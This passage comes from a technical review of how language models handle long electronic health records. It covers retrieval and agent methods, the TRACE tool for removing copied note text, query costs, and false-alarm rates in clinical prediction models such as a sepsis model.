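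*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) looked for the effect in real patient records. The analysis located 366 answers in the records and compared the accuracy of six older models, including versions of GPT-4, by where the answer appeared. Accuracy was highest (59.5%) for answers 20% to 30% of the way through the record and lowest (37.6%) for those 70% to 80% of the way through.

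Basu describes this as a U-shaped curve, but a U would be lowest in the centre and highest at the ends. Accuracy averaged 43.2% over the middle 40% of the record and 45.2% elsewhere. Each tenth of the record contains only about 37 answers, so the best and worst tenths would differ by chance alone. The records also averaged 78,000 tokens, more than twice the GPT-4 versions' limit, so some answers may never have reached the model. The study is therefore weak evidence that position affects accuracy.

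The evidence for an effect of length is stronger. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions during pregnancy, based on the real records of 976 patients at one Chinese hospital. Seventeen models answered each question from three inputs: only the relevant evidence, all records from the day of the decision, or the whole history up to then, which averaged about 31,000 tokens.

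Every model scored lower with the whole history than with only the selected evidence, by 7.6 to 22.7 points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. Differences between patients cannot explain the drop, because the patient and the question stay the same. However, selecting the evidence is already part of the reasoning, so the drop doesn't measure only how well models read long records.

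Most models still did slightly better with the whole history than with only that day's records. Adding the earlier months raised Gemini's score by 1.6 points but lowered that of MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, by 6.8.

Xiang and colleagues also divided the questions into four groups by the length of the history, and accuracy fell with each step to longer histories. They used a language model to compare the explanations from six of the models with the relevant evidence. By this measure, the explanations used less of the evidence as histories grew. But longer histories tend to come from later in pregnancy. All 17 models did worse on a patient's later decisions than on the first, and those decisions may be harder regardless of the length of the history.

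*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its models read complete records, with no retrieval, and answered 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The records ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens.

| Model | Shortest quarter of records | Longest quarter |
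|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3% | 40.6% |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B | 92.6% | 6.2% |

The first two models lost very little. Llama-Poro-2-70B, a model specialised in Finnish, failed almost completely because the longest records exceeded its context window. Truncation can harm a capable model's performance far more than text that goes unused.

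Saukkoriipi and colleagues warn that the quarters contain different patients and different mixes of questions. The declines therefore can't be attributed to length alone, and the same caution applies to the length groups in *ObGynLongBench*.

### From finding facts to judging a whole stay

Retrieval helps most when the record states the answer in a few places. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on three tasks, each with 200 real hospital stays whose notes averaged 74,000 to 108,000 tokens. The models had to list the scans a patient received, give the dates of each antibiotic, and name the diagnoses that mattered most during the stay.

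The software split the notes into 128-token chunks and retrieved up to 60 of them, just under 8,000 tokens in total. The results below are for OpenAI's o4-mini. The antibiotic score is the number of days in both the predicted and true periods, divided by the number of days in either.

| Task | 60 retrieved chunks | Latest 8,000 tokens | Latest 64,000 | Latest 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans (F1) | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
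| Antibiotic dates (overlap) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Main diagnoses (F1) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

For scans, retrieval performed nearly as well as the longest input while using about a sixteenth of the tokens. Each scan is a separate event with a recognisable name, and recent notes leave out most of the earlier scans.

All three models did slightly better on the main diagnoses with recent notes than with a similar amount of retrieved text. Deciding which problems mattered requires a view of the whole stay, and doctors often restate the important ones in their latest notes. Scores varied little whichever input the models received, which Myers and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of scoring such a subjective task.

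Retrieval can also miss facts that are written down. When limited to 20 chunks, it missed useful information for 32% of the antibiotics the team examined. For 22%, the full notes did not contain enough information either, often because treatment had begun at another hospital.

### Why a forecast is harder to search for

A search for "CT scan" can match a note that mentions one, but a patient's record has no passage about a vasopressor she has not yet received. The useful passages describe causes and early signs of the need for one. In the invented pneumonia case, a search for "vasopressor" might find the nurse's note about low blood pressure, but it could easily miss prednisone in the list of home drugs unless the software linked steroids to that need.

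A forecast also depends on how often a finding appears in the record. Suppose two patients each have 40 blood pressure readings, with three low readings for one patient and 20 for the other. If a search for low blood pressure returns three passages, the model receives three low readings for both patients. Normal readings are evidence too, but a search for signs of danger tends to leave them out.

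It is hard to tell whether the software retrieved the right passages for a forecast. When a record contains the answer to a question, evaluators can check whether the retrieved passages include it. For a forecast, they know only whether the event occurred, and a single outcome reveals little about the choice of passages because most patients with a 20% risk never have the event.

### Retrieval by event and time

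*EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) presents a retrieval system for making forecasts from structured records. The system handles numbers differently from other events because embeddings capture the topic of a text better than the size of a number.

The software groups numeric values by measurement and picks the 30 measurements whose names best match the task. A language model narrows these to ten, and the prompt includes the last five values of each. This keeps short trends, such as a rise in creatinine.

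The software puts other events, such as diagnoses and procedures, into chunks of 100 events and scores each chunk by topic and time:

score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × time score

time score = max(e^(−*a*/180), e^(−*b*/3650))

Here *a* is the number of days from the chunk to the prediction, and *b* is the number of days from the patient's first record to the chunk. The formula favours both recent events and the start of the record, where a long illness may first appear. For a patient with a 20-year record, it gives these values:

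| When the events occurred | Time score |
|---|---|
| One month after the first record | 0.99 |
| Ten years before the prediction | 0.37 |
| Eleven months before the prediction | 0.15 |
| One month before the prediction | 0.85 |

With these settings, events from eleven months ago score lowest, well below those from ten years ago. That seems a poor fit for many diseases, although similarity counts three times as much as time.

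The system then searches for up to three rounds. After each round, the language model decides whether it has enough evidence and, if not, writes a new query about one missing point. The system runs one series of searches for evidence that the outcome will occur and another for evidence that it will not, then compares the two.

In one example, GPT-5 had to predict whether a woman would stay in hospital for at least a week after brain surgery. It predicted a long stay when given her most recent events, and again when given the results of ordinary retrieval, which were mostly risk factors. The two-sided search also found signs of rapid recovery, and with those results GPT-5 correctly predicted a short stay; she went home the next day.

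The tests used four tasks from EHRSHOT. The anaemia task has four levels of severity, and the other three are yes-or-no questions. Each score below is macro F1 as a percentage.

| Input to GPT-5 | Long stay | Readmission | Heart attack | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 events | 66.5 | 44.4 | 58.0 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 64.8 | 43.4 | 59.8 | 20.4 |
| Random chunks | 61.5 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
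| EHR-RAG | 70.2 | 60.9 | 76.3 | 44.1 |

Ordinary retrieval did worse than using the latest events on three of the four tasks, and worse than using random chunks on two. Similarity to the question is evidently a poor way to choose passages for a forecast.

EHR-RAG had the best score on every task, but for different reasons. The published percentages for readmission are consistent with a test set of 262 patients. If that is the size, GPT-5 correctly predicted 35 readmissions and made 140 errors in total when given only the latest events. With EHR-RAG, it correctly predicted 25 and made 74 errors. Much of the gain therefore came from predicting readmission less often, which a different threshold might also have achieved. The study reports only yes-or-no answers for this task, so it can't show whether EHR-RAG improved the ranking of patients by risk.

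The heart attack result is a more convincing kind of improvement because, by the same calculation, the system correctly predicted 11 heart attacks instead of 4 and made 17 errors instead of 28. But the 18-point gain over recent events depends on a handful of patients, and Cao and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

The latest 1,000 events are also a weak baseline because they cover only about a sixth of an average EHRSHOT record. The team allowed inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which could probably have held several thousand events. A longer recent history might have narrowed the gap, since longer windows improved some predictions from coded events in the Stanford study.

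Better text selection accounted for only part of the improvement. Removing the rules for event type and time lowered macro F1 by 1.7 points for long stays and 4.0 for anaemia. Removing the two-sided search and comparison lowered it more, by 2.6 and 5.5 points. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on long stays, but the published scores for the two models are identical in every cell, which is almost certainly an error.

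Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, had much less success on the same benchmark. They asked two models with about 7 billion parameters whether patients would receive any of six diagnoses in the year after discharge.

| Diagnosis (F1, %) | Mistral, direct | Mistral, retrieval | Qwen2.5, direct | Qwen2.5, retrieval |
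|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 33.5 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 16.9 |
| High blood pressure | 26.5 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| High blood lipids | 30.3 | 12.7 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 13.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Lupus | 10.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Celiac disease | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

With retrieval, Mistral predicted disease less often, so its accuracy rose and its F1 fell on all six diagnoses. Without retrieval, Qwen's accuracy on celiac disease was 96.05%, but it identified none of the patients who had it. Answering "no" for every patient would have given an accuracy of 96.54%.

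The study is about long patient histories, but the inputs for these predictions averaged only 1,989 tokens. Retrieval had little irrelevant text to remove, so the results provide little evidence about how to handle a long record. They mainly show that small prompted models are poor at predicting rare diseases.

### Agents that search the record themselves

An agent is a language model that can use tools over several steps, for example by searching the record, reading the results and searching again. Xiang and colleagues compared an agent with other ways of reading the same pregnancy histories. The scores below are averages across three Qwen3.5 models. The third column covers questions whose evidence is spread over time.

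| Method | All questions | Evidence spread over time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 59.6% | 56.4% | 30,951 |
| One search | 58.9% | 56.8% | 4,308 |
| One search, favouring recent records | 59.2% | 54.5% | 4,089 |
| Summary updated every seven days of history | 57.9% | 51.7% | 61,968 |
| Agent | 64.2% | 62.1% | 35,786 |

A single search performed as well as using the whole history, with about a seventh of the tokens. Favouring recent records appeared to hurt performance when the evidence was older. The agent scored 4.5 points higher than using the whole history, with a margin of error of 1.6, but used slightly more tokens. Repeated summaries used the most tokens and performed worst on evidence spread over time, perhaps because a detail left out of one summary cannot be recovered in the next.

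In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) separated the effect of working in steps from the effect of having to find the evidence. They built fictional patients from medical exam questions and tested three models on 100 of them. Each model answered once from the relevant parts of the chart, worked as an agent with the same text, or worked as an agent that had to fetch the text itself, using 13 tools and at most 40 actions. The scores for GPT 5.3 run from 0 to 1.

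| Task | Text supplied, one answer | Text supplied, agent | Agent fetches text |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the patient's diagnoses | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Summarise the chart | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 |
| Find the relevant sections | 0.826 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| Infer the reason for a scan | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.521 |

When GPT 5.3 already had the text, working in steps made it worse at all four tasks. Fetching its own evidence greatly improved its diagnoses but made its summaries even worse. An agent can look up one suspected disease after another, but a summary has to cover findings it may never search for. Some sessions also ended without a usable answer and scored zero. Across the study, these failed sessions used an average of 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones.

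The gain on diagnoses is hard to interpret. Llama 4 Scout scored lowest of the three models when it received the text directly (0.554) but highest when it fetched the text itself (0.894). Better reasoning probably doesn't explain that reversal. The tools may have presented the diagnoses in a form that was easier to copy. The task also concerns conditions the patient already has, so it doesn't test forecasting.

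The evidence on whether repeated searching improves forecasts is mixed. When Cao and colleagues limited EHR-RAG to one round of searching, macro F1 fell by 2.0 points for long stays and 2.6 for anaemia. They also tested a general-purpose agent that searched three times without EHR-RAG's rules for event type and time. It beat a single ordinary search on readmission and anaemia but did worse on long stays and heart attacks.

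## Removing copied and templated text before the model reads

Retrieval shortens a record by picking passages for one question. Another approach is to shorten it before anyone asks a question, by deleting text that staff copied or software inserted. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* describes TRACE (Template Reuse And Copied Elements), a tool that Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues at Stanford University built to do this.

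### How much of a note is new

Cahoon and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Wang, Khanna and Najafi traced the source of the text in 23,630 inpatient progress notes. The notes' authors wrote 18% of the text themselves, copied 46%, and took 36% from templates. According to *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, a conference abstract on the same notes, the template share includes fixed wording as well as laboratory results and vital signs that software fills in, which can change every day.

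Copying seems to have become more common. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, studied progress notes from one intensive care unit in Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they entered themselves fell from 18% to 9%.

Nurses and therapists copy text too. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record. By that definition, 50.1% of all words were duplicated, and the share approached 60% in the largest records.

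Such repetition can fill much of a limited input. Suppose a 16,000-token limit holds a patient's last ten progress notes, at 1,600 tokens each. If 18% of the text is newly written, it takes up only about 2,900 tokens. Removing the 46% that is copied would shorten each note to 864 tokens, and the same limit would hold 18 notes.

### How TRACE finds repeated text

Stanford uses Epic's record software, whose database lists the templates and earlier notes that the author of each note drew on, but not which words came from where. TRACE therefore compares the note with each listed source. It finds the longest run of characters the two share, then searches the text on either side for further matches. It ignores matches shorter than 50 characters, so headings and other short fragments stay in the note. TRACE then deletes all the template text, and for copied text it keeps the first instance and deletes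 the later ones.

Some notes, including all those in MIMIC-III, have no list of sources. TRACE therefore also counts repeated sentences and paragraphs of at least 50 characters, excluding spaces, in all notes. It treats a passage as template text if it appears in more than five patients' records, and as copied if it appears more than once in a single patient's record.

Suppose the woman with pneumonia in the earlier example has this progress note on day 5:

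| Sentence in the note | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I have reviewed this patient's medications, allergies and recent laboratory results. | Template | Deleted |
| Takes prednisone 10 mg daily for rheumatoid arthritis, started six years ago. | Admission note | Deleted here, kept in the admission note |
| Increased work of breathing through the night and now needs 8 litres of oxygen by mask. | Day 2 note, with "6" changed to "8" | "8 litres of oxygen by mask." |
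| Less alert this morning, and blood pressure is lower than yesterday. | Written today | Kept |
| Crackles at the right lung base. | Day 4 note | Kept, because it is under 50 characters |

The note shrinks from about 350 characters to 130. In the edited sentence, TRACE deletes the 60 characters before the changed number because they match the day 2 note. It keeps the new number and the short phrase after it. A search for identical sentences would have treated the whole sentence as new.

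### What TRACE removed

The team ran TRACE on the full records of 1,000 patients, which contained 435,797 notes. It removed 47.3% of the text, an average of 220,167 tokens per patient. The average reduction per patient was smaller, at 38.9%, because long records lost a larger share. TRACE removed a smaller share from the groups the team used to test predictions: 31% in obstetrics, 30% for Stanford inpatients and 12% in MIMIC-III.

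Two annotators reviewed a mix of random passages and passages that TRACE had marked as template text. They judged that authors had written 0.3% to 6.6% of the marked text, depending on the annotator and the step that had marked it. They judged that authors had written 15% to 24% of the random passages. The annotators could not identify the source of another 7% to 16% of the marked text, so authors may have written more of it than these figures show.

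That check did not cover copied text, which made up at least 77% of what TRACE flagged, because the team had no reliable record of what staff had pasted. Mistakes in flagging copied text matter less, since one instance of the text stays in the record.

Removing text because it is repeated can also remove clinical findings. In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023) classified the duplicated text in notes from MIMIC-III and from Mount Sinai, a New York health system. Removing all duplicates cut the number of tokens by 41%, while removing only repetition within a note and stock phrases without clinical content, such as "See flowsheet for further details", cut it by 1.6%. Although their classifier missed about a fifth of the irrelevant sentences, most of the duplicated text still seems to have had some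 clinical meaning.

Many patients' notes might contain the sentence "Abdomen soft, non-tender and non-distended, with normal bowel sounds in all four quadrants". TRACE would delete it from all of them, so a model could no longer distinguish a normal examination from one that nobody did. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for standard examination text.

### Predictions from original and cleaned notes

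The team tested predictions of two outcomes, postpartum haemorrhage (severe bleeding after birth) and readmission within 30 days. They used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to turn the latest 32,000 tokens of each patient's notes into an embedding, then trained decision trees on the embeddings. For haemorrhage, they used notes written up to an hour before delivery.

Sensitivity is the share of events the model predicted, and specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it classified correctly. Each cell shows the result for the original notes, then for the cleaned notes.

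| Task | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum haemorrhage | 0.747 → 0.751 | 59% → 53% | 75% → 82% |
| Readmission, Stanford | 0.802 → 0.803 | 63% → 68% | 80% → 76% |
| Readmission, MIMIC-III | 0.712 → 0.708 | 39% → 44% | 85% → 83% |

Based on the 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC differences, a loss of more than 0.015 is unlikely on any task. However, the intervals don't include the variation that retraining the classifiers would cause.

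The shifts in sensitivity and specificity may come more from the thresholds than from the text. The team set each classifier's threshold separately to maximise F1 on part of the training data. When they lowered TRACE's minimum match from 50 characters to 25, sensitivity for haemorrhage rose from 53% to 62%, while AUROC fell only from 0.751 to 0.748. A hospital that switched to cleaned notes would still need to reset its alarm threshold.

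The team also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to a million tokens per patient and asked it to predict five-year survival after a liver transplant. F1 was 0.36 with the original notes and 0.35 with the cleaned ones. These scores are weak evidence that cleaning is harmless, because the model predicted the outcome for about 80% of patients although it occurred in only 19%.

### Why more history did not help

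Cleaning lets a model read further back in the record within the same token limit. If TRACE removes 30% of the text evenly across the record, 32,000 tokens of cleaned text cover about 45,700 tokens of the original. The classifiers could therefore use older notes, but their predictions did not improve.

Some patients may have had no older notes to add. The average MIMIC-III admission is well under 32,000 tokens, so many of these records would have fitted within the limit before cleaning. For those patients, the result shows only that the classifier did not need the deleted text.

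Recent notes may also already contain the older facts. If doctors copy the line about prednisone into every progress note, the latest notes include it even before cleaning. TRACE then replaces the copies with the original, which gives the model no new information.

The outcomes may not depend much on older history. Severe bleeding after birth depends partly on the labour itself, and Wornow and colleagues found that longer context windows did little to improve predictions of readmission.

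Alternatively, the older text may have reached the model but had little effect on the embedding. The model takes its embedding from the final token, so 4,096 numbers must represent up to 32,000 tokens (*Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025). *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that such embeddings depend heavily on text near the end of the input.

Other designs have a different bias. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined several Wikipedia articles into documents of up to 8,192 tokens and embedded them with two other models. Whichever article came first influenced the embedding most.

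The embedding is a plausible cause, because the same Qwen3 model performed no better with the longest coded histories that Hegselmann and colleagues gave it than with shorter ones. But lists of codes differ from notes, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

It's also possible that the extra history helped, the deletions did harm, and the two effects cancelled out. A few more experiments could distinguish between these explanations.

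| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Most records already fitted | Test only patients with more than 32,000 tokens | Cleaning improves their predictions |
| Recent notes repeat the older facts | Predict from older notes alone, then from both | Older notes predict well alone but add nothing |
| The outcome doesn't depend on older history | Predict from older notes alone | Predictions are poor |
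| The embedding loses older text | Embed older and recent notes separately and use both | Predictions improve |
| Gains and losses cancel out | Clean the notes without adding older ones | Predictions get worse |

Deleting random passages of the same total length would be a useful control. Cahoon and colleagues used this control when they asked a model to find facts in the notes, such as a history of hepatitis, and TRACE did better than random deletion. If random deletion also left the AUROC for readmission unchanged, the result would reflect how little of the text the task needs rather than how well TRACE chooses what to delete.

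### Keeping the first copy or the last

TRACE keeps the first copy of repeated text, which conflicts with a truncation rule that keeps the latest text. In the invented case, the cleaned record mentions prednisone only in the admission note. If that record is still too long, truncation removes the note and, with it, the only mention of the drug. Without cleaning, the model could have read about prednisone in the day 5 note.

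This could happen often in long records. The figures for the 1,000 patients imply an average of about 466,000 tokens before cleaning and 245,000 after. A 32,000-token limit would cover only the last 13% of the cleaned record. A lasting fact first recorded before that portion would be lost, however often staff had repeated it.

Keeping the last copy, as Hegselmann and colleagues did with medical codes, would avoid this, but the last copy may be out of date. A word like "today" refers to the right day only in the first copy. Grattan and colleagues checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes and found at least one error in 86% of them. In one example, copied text described an improvement "today" and a plan to stop dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, but the patient had since got worse and staff had restarted the drug.

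The last copy is therefore the better one to keep for lasting facts, such as a drug taken at home, and the first is better for events. Software could keep the last copy and add the date of the first, which would take only a few more tokens.

### Whether repetition carries information

Steinkamp and colleagues suggest that duplication is so common because some information stays true and relevant, and copying is the main way to keep it visible. If so, the copies may help predict what happens next. A problem that doctors copy into every note for six days is probably still active, and one that disappears after day 2 has probably resolved. Once the duplicates are removed, each problem appears only once, so the model can't distinguish them by how long doctors kept mentioning them.

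Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, found that removing duplicates usually did little harm and sometimes improved predictions. They could also turn correct predictions into wrong ones just by adding duplicate notes, so some models evidently give weight to repetition even when it means nothing.

Researchers can also keep repeated text but separate it from new text. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, for software that learns to choose ventilator settings from MIMIC-III records. They split the notes for each four-hour period into sentences that had appeared before and new ones, then embedded the two groups separately.

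The software chose better settings with the separated text than with ordinary notes, according to all four of the team's estimates. Ordinary notes gave no consistent improvement over measurements alone. The separated version also described the notes with 128 numbers instead of 64, which could account for some of the gain. The team didn't test the new sentences alone, so it's unclear whether the repeated ones were useful. The estimates come from past records rather than from patients treated with the software's settings.

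### The cost of reading whole charts

Cahoon and colleagues estimated how much money TRACE could save Stanford Health Care if a language model read a patient's whole record for every query. They multiplied the 220,167 tokens saved per query by the number of queries and the price per token. Stanford had 2,058,497 patient encounters in its 2024 financial year. The table gives first-year savings after subtracting the cost of running TRACE, at September 2026 prices.

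| Model | Price per million input tokens | One query per four encounters | One per encounter | Five per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.12 million | $4.52 million | $22.65 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.55 million | $2.25 million | $11.32 million |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.21 million | $0.89 million | $4.52 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.07 million | $0.33 million | $1.68 million |

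TRACE is cheap to run. The team put the computing cost at $13,403 for cleaning the records of about 3 million patients, plus $1,206 a year for new notes. These figures exclude storage and other operating costs.

The savings depend heavily on the choice of model. An earlier estimate, based on GPT-5.2 pro at its February 2026 price of $21 per million tokens, was $9.5 million a year for one query per encounter. The current estimate also assumes constant prices and no discounts for repeated text or batch processing.

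The assumption that every query covers the whole record matters even more. With GPT-6 Astra, reading an average record from the sample would cost about $4.66 before cleaning and $2.46 after. Reading only 8,000 retrieved tokens would cost 8 cents. With a 32,000-token limit, as in the prediction tests, a query would cost at most 32 cents, and cleaning would save nothing if older notes filled the space it freed.

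Savings would also be smaller where records are shorter. The Stanford sample averaged 1.57 million characters per patient, in notes dating back as far as 1998. Steinkamp and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 98,000 characters over six years at Penn. If TRACE removed the same share of an average Penn record, it would save about 14 cents per query with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $2.20 at Stanford.

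## From test scores to use in hospitals

Before adopting a prediction model, a hospital has to weigh the price of each query, whether the model beats simpler software on the hospital's own patients, and what staff will do with the alarms. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied accuracy, data needs, cost and safety together at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

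### One method at two medical centres

The team predicted admissions after a return visit, in which a patient sent home from an emergency department comes back within nine days and is admitted to the hospital. They sampled 100,000 emergency visits at Weill Cornell and 10,000 at Vanderbilt, from 2022 to 2025. Such an admission followed 1,247 visits (1.25%) at Weill Cornell and 106 (1.06%) at Vanderbilt.

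The language model first summarized how ill the patient was, based on the notes and structured record of that visit. This shortened the notes enough to fit the token limit, which other studies do with a truncation rule. In a second prompt, the team gave the model the summary and the structured data and asked whether the patient would return and need admission. They calculated a probability from the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Some prompts also included similar past patients, up to three who had returned and three who had not.

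To avoid leakage, the team used only notes from the visit itself and left out discharge instructions. But the structured data included diagnoses. If staff coded some of these after the patient left, the input to every model in the study included information that a doctor would not have had at discharge.

| Model | Weill Cornell (AUROC) | Vanderbilt (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on structured data | 0.691 | 0.799 |
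| Decision trees on structured data | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-8B, best prompt | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Weill Cornell) or GPT-5 mini (Vanderbilt), best prompt | 0.746 | 0.789 |

At Weill Cornell, Gemini beat the decision trees by 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.045. That interval barely excludes zero and doesn't account for the team having picked the best of four prompts. At Vanderbilt, logistic regression did slightly better than GPT-5 mini, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.176 to 0.068, so either could be the better model.

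Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model helps where the structured record captures little of the risk and adds nothing where it captures most of it. They may be right, but they did not run the language model on structured data alone, so we don't know how much the notes contributed. The two centres also used different commercial models. The only language model used at both, Qwen3-8B, scored below the best conventional model at each centre.

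Adding similar patients to the prompt raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.703 to 0.746 but gave no consistent gain at Vanderbilt. Vanderbilt's smaller pool of examples could explain the difference. The team drew the examples from the earliest 10% of cases, which included about 125 return admissions at Weill Cornell and about 11 at Vanderbilt. With so few to choose from, the three patients chosen may not have been very similar. The team did not test random patients as a control.

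Gemini had a higher AUROC than the decision trees but flagged fewer of the return admissions. At the thresholds the team used, the trees flagged 172 of the 231 return admissions in the shared test set, and Gemini flagged 164. The trees flagged 38 that Gemini missed, and Gemini flagged 30 that the trees missed.

### Data, cost and invented facts

To reproduce the Weill Cornell result, a hospital would need notes, structured data and a library of past visits with known outcomes. Simpler ways of using the notes were unreliable. Adding an embedding of the notes to the decision trees lowered AUROC from 0.723 to 0.666 at Weill Cornell but raised it from 0.720 to 0.765 at Vanderbilt. Embeddings of the model's summaries did not help at either centre.

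The paper reports that Gemini used about 56,300 tokens per visit across four separate experiments, but a hospital would run only one of them. The best prompt took 17,632 tokens and 1.4 seconds per visit. At $0.75 per million tokens, the September 2026 input price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, 100,000 visits would cost about $1,300, or somewhat more because output tokens cost extra. A hospital is therefore unlikely to choose or reject Gemini because of its price, although logistic regression is still far cheaper. It trains in under three minutes on an ordinary processor and makes a prediction in about a millisecond.

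The summaries are a bigger worry. An automatic check found at least one unsupported clinical fact, usually a diagnosis, in 24.2% of Gemini's summaries and 21.7% of Qwen's. Such a fact goes into the second prompt, where it can raise the predicted risk, and a doctor who reads the summary may believe it. The check covered only Weill Cornell and could not detect a wrong judgement of severity. No doctor reviewed the flagged facts.

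Liu and colleagues did not evaluate calibration. The raw probabilities are probably much too high when the prompt includes examples, because half of the example patients returned, compared with about 1% of real patients. In the cancer study, the model was more likely to predict death when more of the example patients had died, even when the examples were random.

### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

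AUROC doesn't depend on how common an event is, but the number of false alarms does. Let *q* be the share of patients who have the event, *s* the share of those patients whom the model flags, and *f* the share of all other patients whom it flags. Then

precision = *sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

The same AUROC can correspond to many pairs of *s* and *f*. If the risk scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.746 can have a threshold where *s* = 68% and *f* = 32%, and a model with an AUROC of 0.90 can have one where *s* = 82% and *f* = 18%. The table applies these figures to 100,000 visits.

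| AUROC | Patients with the event | Events caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.746 | 1,250 | 850 | 31,600 | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 1,250 | 1,025 | 17,775 | 5.5% |
| 0.90 | 20,000 | 16,400 | 14,400 | 53% |

At Weill Cornell's event rate, a model with Gemini's AUROC would raise about 37 false alarms for each correct one. A model with an AUROC of 0.90 would still raise 17. If a fifth of patients had the event, more than half of that model's alarms would be correct.

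If the Weill Cornell model flagged only 1% of the patients who did not return, it would catch about 100 of the 1,250 who did, and nine in ten alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the share of returning patients it flags (*s*) would have to be 79 times the share of non-returning patients it flags (*f*).

Readmission is about ten times as common as this event, and in NYUTron's live test about four in five alarms were still false.

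### A sepsis model and its alerts

Hospitals' experience with their most widely used prediction models, which are not language models, shows what a language model would face there. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the updated sepsis model from Epic, the medical records software company. The model is a set of decision trees that each hospital system trains on its own structured data. In May 2025, 78 organisations were using it, and another 125 were using the original version.

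From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in nine Mass General Brigham hospitals every 15 minutes. Staff could not see the scores, so the test shows how the model performs before adoption, when its alerts cannot affect treatment. The data cover 198,494 hospital encounters, including visits by people the emergency department sent home.

Doctors and agencies define sepsis differently, so the team used three definitions. Epic designed the model for Sepsis-3, which is common in research. SEP-1 is used to report hospital quality in the US, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a public health measure.

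| Definition | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Precision at the chosen threshold | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 0.06 |

For Sepsis-3, that threshold flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours, but for a quarter of cases it was less than an hour. Precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold, including the high ones that few patients reached.

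An ECE of 0.05 is high relative to the event rate. Giving every patient a risk of zero would have produced an ECE of 0.029 for Sepsis-3, so the model's scores are less well calibrated than a constant prediction of zero. Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital could correct the probabilities with data on its own patients, as Lee and colleagues did for MedJev, but that would not improve precision.

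Easy cases also raise the overall AUROC. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom sepsis is harder to predict, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

A test with hidden scores can't show whether alerts help patients. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of models in actual use and finds that the results vary widely.

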